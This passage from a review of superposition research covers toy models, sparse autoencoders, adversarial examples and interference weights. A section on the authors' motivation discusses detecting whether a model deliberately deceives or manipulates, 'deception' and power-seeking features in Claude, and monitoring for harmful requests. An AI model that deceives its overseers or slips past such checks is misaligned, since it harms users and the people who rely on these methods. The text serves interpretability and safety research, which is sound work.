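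Heimersheim worked on all three studies, so the criticism and the fix came partly from the original team. Together, the studies show that sparse features and too few neurons do not guarantee computation in superposition. The absolute-value model did share neurons under a squared loss. This may be because its output has a ReLU, which can remove negative interference, and the 50-neuron network's output does not.

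### Signs of superposition in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues compared their toy models with earlier observations of real networks. Real layers often contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as the absolute-value model does at moderate sparsity. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers. The toy models would predict this if later features are rarer, as floppy ears are rarer than edges in photographs. Neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic. One job of that layer may be to distinguish uses of the same word, such as "die" in English and in German. Each use is rare, so the toy models would predict many polysemantic neurons there too.

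These explanations are for facts that were already known, and nobody had measured how sparse the relevant features are. The researchers still expected superposition itself and the mix of neuron types to carry over to real networks.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked inside language models more directly. They searched Pythia, a family of open models, for neurons that detect particular two-word compounds. According to Shi and colleagues, single neurons in early layers responded to a compound but also to unrelated phrases, while the sum of three neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly. This is the pattern to expect if features are spread over shared neurons. But the study did not count features, so it could not show that features outnumber neurons.

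A network that computes in superposition, using overlapping feature directions, has to suppress interference while preserving real signals, so it should react more readily to a change along one feature direction than to a change along a mixture of two. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, altered activations in an early layer of six language models and measured how large the change had to be before later activations shifted substantially. They summarised the results with an exponent, which is 2 if mixtures shift later activations as easily as single directions do, and higher if single directions shift them more easily.

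In the model Gemma-2-9B, directions for concepts such as gender and sentiment had an average exponent of 2.42, compared with 2.03 for random directions. Concept directions also had exponents above 2 in the other five models. In a toy network whose features were known, the true directions had exponents between 3 and 3.4, and the exponent fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

The result shows that the models treat some directions specially, but it doesn't show how many. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the models' resistance to small changes could have a cause other than error correction. They describe the existing evidence for superposition in language models as indirect and based mainly on the interpretable directions that sparse autoencoders extract.

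### Does superposition explain why wider models do better?

Language models improve predictably as they get larger, and Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that superposition is part of the reason. Shi and colleagues summarise the argument. If a model stores many features in directions spread evenly through an m-dimensional space, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/m. The loss depends on the square of the interference, so it should also fall as 1/m, halving when the width m doubles. Simulations in a toy model matched this prediction. When feature frequencies fall off steeply enough, the exponent on m depends on those frequencies instead.

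In real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) as one feature. They measured the lengths and overlaps of the rows of the language-model head, the final matrix that turns a hidden vector into a score for every token. They also fitted loss against width across open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. Token frequencies fell in the range where the theory expects loss to be roughly inversely proportional to width.

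Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one tests a quantitative prediction about real models, and the prediction was nearly right. The measured exponent still differs from the predicted value of 1 by more than twice the stated uncertainty. The head is also a favourable place to look for superposition, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has dimensions, so the rows must overlap. Liu and colleagues did not measure intermediate layers, where it is an open question whether superposition exists. A matching exponent also doesn't show that interference causes the loss, since another mechanism could produce a similar curve.

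*Emergent phases of superposition* finds that the toy model's loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width at which every feature is stored. Below that width, most of the loss comes from missing features, and adding width reduces it much less. Applying the 1/m law to a language model therefore assumes that the model already represents all the relevant features, at least in its output head.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

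Neurons can become polysemantic even when a model has enough of them to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found this in small models trained with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can lead several features to settle on the same neuron, and training with noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there. Such collisions are common even in wide layers. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron on average.

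This weakens the argument from polysemantic neurons to superposition, which was much of the original case for superposition in real networks. It doesn't affect the toy-model results, because those models demonstrably store more features than they have dimensions. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a large model comes from crowding and how much comes from accidents of training or from rotated directions. The distinction matters in practice because adding neurons would relieve crowding but would not necessarily prevent accidental sharing.

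### Features that are not single directions

In the toy models, each feature is one number stored along one direction, but Engels and colleagues (2025) found language models that represent days of the week, months and years as circles in two-dimensional planes. Shi and colleagues report that replacing the activations in such a plane changed the models' answers on two templated tasks, so the models use these representations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that a model performing a counting task represents the quantity along a curve that bends through several dimensions.

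These findings are evidence against the strong claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against overlap, because features that lie on planes or curves can also share dimensions with other features. The findings do make it unclear what counts as one feature, and therefore whether features outnumber dimensions. For example, a circle representing the months could be one two-dimensional feature or twelve related ones.

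The circles in real models could also come from ordinary one-dimensional features. In Prieto and colleagues' toy model, compression arranged single, correlated words, the names of the months, in a circle.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that causes a network to make a mistake. Elhage and colleagues saw a possible link to superposition, because an attacker can distort the readout of one feature by slightly changing many others that interfere with it, each in the direction that adds to the error.

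The researchers allowed attacks to change an input by up to a tenth of the average input size. Automatic searches for the worst change often failed on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were at zero and provided no gradient, so the researchers calculated the attacks directly. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

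A short calculation shows why superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks should go together. Before the bias and the ReLU, an attacker can shift feature i's readout by at most the size of the input change times the length of row i of WᵀW. If Wᵢ has length 1, that row's squared length is 1/Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the feature's dimensionality. The largest squared error an attacker can cause is therefore twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for a feature with its own dimension, and two and a half times as large for a feature in a pentagon.

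Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it. They noted that superposition would also explain why robust networks tend to perform worse and why attacks often transfer between models. Training their toy model to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as large as the input.

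Later researchers first tested these ideas on small classifiers. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) in which a classifier squeezes its input through a narrow linear layer. The attacks found by search pointed almost exactly in the directions expected from the overlaps between classes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When correlations in the data forced separately trained models into similar arrangements, the share of attacks that transferred between models rose from 5% to 98%. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Superposition is therefore enough to make these models vulnerable. In more realistic image classifiers, the researchers found only correlations between attacks and overlaps, which grew stronger as the layer narrowed.

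For larger networks, the results depend on how researchers estimate the number of features. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability to these examples and features per dimension. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs activations from a few learned directions. It reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust versions of ResNet18, which is consistent with less superposition but could have other causes.

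Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but reached a different result. They calculated each learned direction's share of the total activation, took the entropy H of those shares, and used exp(H) as the effective number of features. For four directions, this number is four if all are equally active and close to one if a single direction dominates. In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

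If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should lower this number. Bereska and colleagues found that the number fell when the task was hard or the network small, but could rise when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, even as robustness improved. The rise does not contradict the experiments with narrow layers, because a network with spare capacity may be able to add features without making them overlap more. But it does mean that a more robust network doesn't necessarily have fewer features to untangle.

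## Why did the authors see superposition as an obstacle, and what came of their remedies?

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Testing can't provide that confidence, because the behaviour might appear only on untested inputs. They thought the most promising approach was to "identify and enumerate over all features" in the model, but superposition makes the features hard to list.

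### Why a list of features would help

A complete list of features would give researchers "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". They could make claims about every feature, or rule out certain circuits, which are groups of features and the weights connecting them. The list would also help them find dangers nobody has anticipated, since they could go through it without knowing what to look for.

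If a layer has a privileged basis and no superposition, researchers should be able to find its features by listing its neurons. With superposition, neither the neurons nor the weights between them are a reliable guide. Even checking for a known feature can mislead. If a researcher has a direction for deception and the features are arranged in a pentagon, an input containing only a neighbouring, unrelated feature still has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with that direction. The researcher also can't subtract each known direction to make the remaining features easier to find, because this removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

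The experiments with correlated features suggested that studying one domain at a time could avoid much of the overlap between features. Elhage and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for safety, because safety claims have to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

In a footnote, they also cautioned against trying to show that "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature", because a model that represents the world will probably represent deception too. Their example of a better claim was "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". Supporting such a claim requires both a list of the features and a reliable account of the connections between them.

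### Three remedies and their expected costs

The researchers saw three options: train models without superposition, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two by training models whose directions are easier to find. They believed all three would work in toy models but be very difficult in competitive language models.

A penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations is enough to eliminate superposition from the toy model, but the model then drops its less important features and its loss rises. In a language model, the drop in performance could be large because many features are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models had information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. For features active on one input in a million, the compressed-sensing formula gives a limit of about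 72,000 features per dimension, ignoring the constant. A model without superposition might therefore need far more neurons to represent the same features.

Finding the feature directions after training doesn't harm the model, but the researchers foresaw four difficulties. Nobody knows how many features to look for. The features would be "virtual neurons", one step removed from the network's visible structure. The computation would be enormous, because it would start from a table of activations for millions of neurons on billions of tokens and might look for a thousand times as many features as neurons. Finally, interference adds to the loss during training and so pushes the model towards less superposition, but this can't help once training is over and the superposition is fixed.

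### Training models without superposition

Anthropic tried training models without superposition but gave up on the approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features.

Bricken and colleagues illustrate the reason with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must otherwise guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, is therefore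 lower for the polysemantic neuron. They concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. However, their example depends on having too few neurons, because with four the model could give each feature its own and predict every token.

In toy-model experiments in 2022, Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons to each layer made the models more monosemantic but required more compute. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead restricted the connections, training transformers in which most weights are zero. They could isolate small, understandable circuits for simple tasks, but sparser weights made the models less capable, and scaling the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

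Elhage and colleagues had suggested using a mixture-of-experts model to get many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Such a model divides its neurons into blocks, called experts, and a router activates only a few experts for each token. Neurons that specialise in German, for example, need not run on French text. The researchers expected a model with these extra neurons to use less superposition.

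Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by splitting the toy model's hidden layer into experts. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the ordinary model stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the same dimensions were divided among more experts. The expert models also had a higher loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Part of the reduction in superposition thus seems to come from storing fewer features. The sharp boundaries in the original phase diagrams also largely disappeared. Those boundaries had given Elhage and colleagues hope that superposition could be eliminated rather than only reduced.

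Large models show a similar trend. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they looked for the neurons that best predicted whether it was present. In mixture-of-experts models, but not in ordinary ones, a single neuron often did nearly as well as 64. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better on this test than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size does not explain the difference. Neurons also matched single concepts more cleanly in models that activate a smaller share of their experts.

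This supports the prediction for neurons but doesn't measure superposition. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already separated some of the concepts. A neuron that detects one of the 58 concepts well may also respond to concepts that nobody tested.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most later work has gone into finding the directions after training. This is called dictionary learning, and it is the same problem as the sparse coding that recovered word senses from embeddings. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, does roughly the reverse of the toy model. It takes a vector x of activations from the network under study and expands it into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x:

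fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x′ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The vector eᵢ detects feature i, and dᵢ is the feature's estimated direction. The biases bᵢ and c are learned too. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder uses few of them on each input, and λ sets the balance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, include the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise evade the penalty by making every fᵢ small and every dᵢ long.

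The penalty also lowers the estimated strengths. If a single feature has a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 1, and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at an estimate of 0.9. Later designs limit the number of active features directly, for example by keeping only the k largest values.

Bricken and colleagues worried that dictionary-learning algorithms more powerful than a sparse autoencoder might recover features that the network itself could not access. A sparse autoencoder resembles a layer of the network, so its ability to separate features should be similar. It is also easy to train on billions of examples.

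### From toy data to Claude

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tried the method within months of the toy-model paper. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), they generated artificial activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. To measure recovery, they matched each true direction with the most similar learned one and averaged the cosine similarities. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary.

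If the sparsity penalty λ was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well but found the wrong directions. In a real network the true directions are unknown, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of success, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. When they applied the method to a language model with 31 million parameters, the results differed so much from those on artificial data that the researchers could not tell whether it had worked.

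Clearer results on language models came in 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic worked on the problem in parallel. The Anthropic team studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 in detail.

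One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches the feature, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Tests of the feature's effects are especially useful because the autoencoder is trained only on the activations, not on what the model later does with them. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

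Bricken and colleagues measured how much the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the model's loss, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released in March 2024. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many responded to their concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. Changing a feature's value altered the model's output in the expected way.

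Some features concerned deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without itself lying. This was also the point of the earlier footnote about deception features. The dictionaries were also incomplete, so a feature missing from them could still exist in the model.

### Doubts about the recovered features

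The Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Enlarging the dictionary was inefficient, because about 65% of the features in the largest one were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens. Growing the dictionary about eightfold, from 4 million to 34 million features, therefore raised the number of live features only about fourfold, from 2.7 million to 12 million.

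Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. In the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary summarises a larger set of true features, which would make the exact number less important. But splitting can leave gaps in a feature. The main Arabic feature often failed to fire on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead, so someone monitoring only the main feature would miss those cases.

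Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learned different features, which makes it harder to treat any one autoencoder's features as the model's own. In the same year, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoder features did worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations using labelled examples. The team gave autoencoders lower priority. The comparison counts against using autoencoders to monitor for a known danger, but a probe can't discover a feature that nobody thought to label.

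The standard quality scores are also less informative than they seemed. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar scores for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling their model's weights. When they inspected the resulting features by hand, they found mostly features for single tokens, along with others they could not interpret. This difference from the trained model is largely absent from the automatic scores.

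*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally frequent, three of four autoencoder designs recovered almost none of the true directions, although they explained about 67% of the variance. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 99.9%. When frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in real models, that design recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common features.

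This was a much harder test than Conjecture's, with 32 features per dimension rather than two. The compressed-sensing expression E log(n/E) gives a minimum width of about 101 here, ignoring the constant, so the data were close to the theoretical limit. One design's success shows that the directions could be learned when features were equally frequent. But a list of features meant to rule out dangers must include the rare ones, and every design missed most of them.

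Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders on language models with versions whose detectors or directions stayed at their random starting values, and with a version whose directions could move only slightly. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. Normal autoencoders were significantly better in most comparisons, but the gaps were small.

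In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Moving it as far as the rule allows can raise its similarity to that feature to about 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This version's good scores may therefore partly reflect real learning, but they still show that a high score doesn't establish that a dictionary contains the network's true features.

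### Interference between features' connections

Even a perfect dictionary would leave part of the problem unsolved. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that superposition also affects the connections between features. The original toy model illustrates this if we treat it as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to every other feature with a weight of 0. But when five features are arranged in a pentagon, their directions overlap, which also connects each feature to the other four. These extra connections, called interference weights, are side effects of compression and generally don't help the model.

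In a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, Olah and colleagues compared two training runs from different random starts. The useful connections were strong in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They saw a similar pattern in the one-layer language model from 2023. Useful and interfering connections can be the same size, so ignoring all small weights does not solve the problem.

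Removing each connection in turn to measure whether the loss rises is impractical, because two layers with 10 million features each have 100 trillion possible connections. Estimates that take less computation, such as a connection's average effect on typical inputs, looked promising in toy models. Olah and colleagues call their results very preliminary, but say that interference weights may be the fundamental bottleneck for understanding a model's circuits across all inputs. Researchers would need that understanding to claim that deception features play no part in certain circuits. It is also unclear whether safety researchers could ignore interference weights, which are real connections and may contribute to adversarial examples.

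Anthropic designed its attribution graphs largely to avoid this problem. Such a graph traces which features led to one output, so it doesn't need to describe every possible connection. By July 2025, the company was building on cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use sparse features to imitate a layer's computation rather than rebuild its activations. These transcoders had tens of millions of features, and the researchers worried that they would eventually need billions.

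By September 2026, sparse autoencoders were one of several approaches. Shi and colleagues also describe supervised probes, transcoders and related replacements for parts of a network, and methods that split the trained weights into components. They find recovered features useful for detecting concepts and changing behaviour in particular settings. They also rank the claims that such methods can support. The weakest is that a property is present in the activations, which a successful probe can show. The strongest is an explanation of the network's computation, which requires changing a feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.
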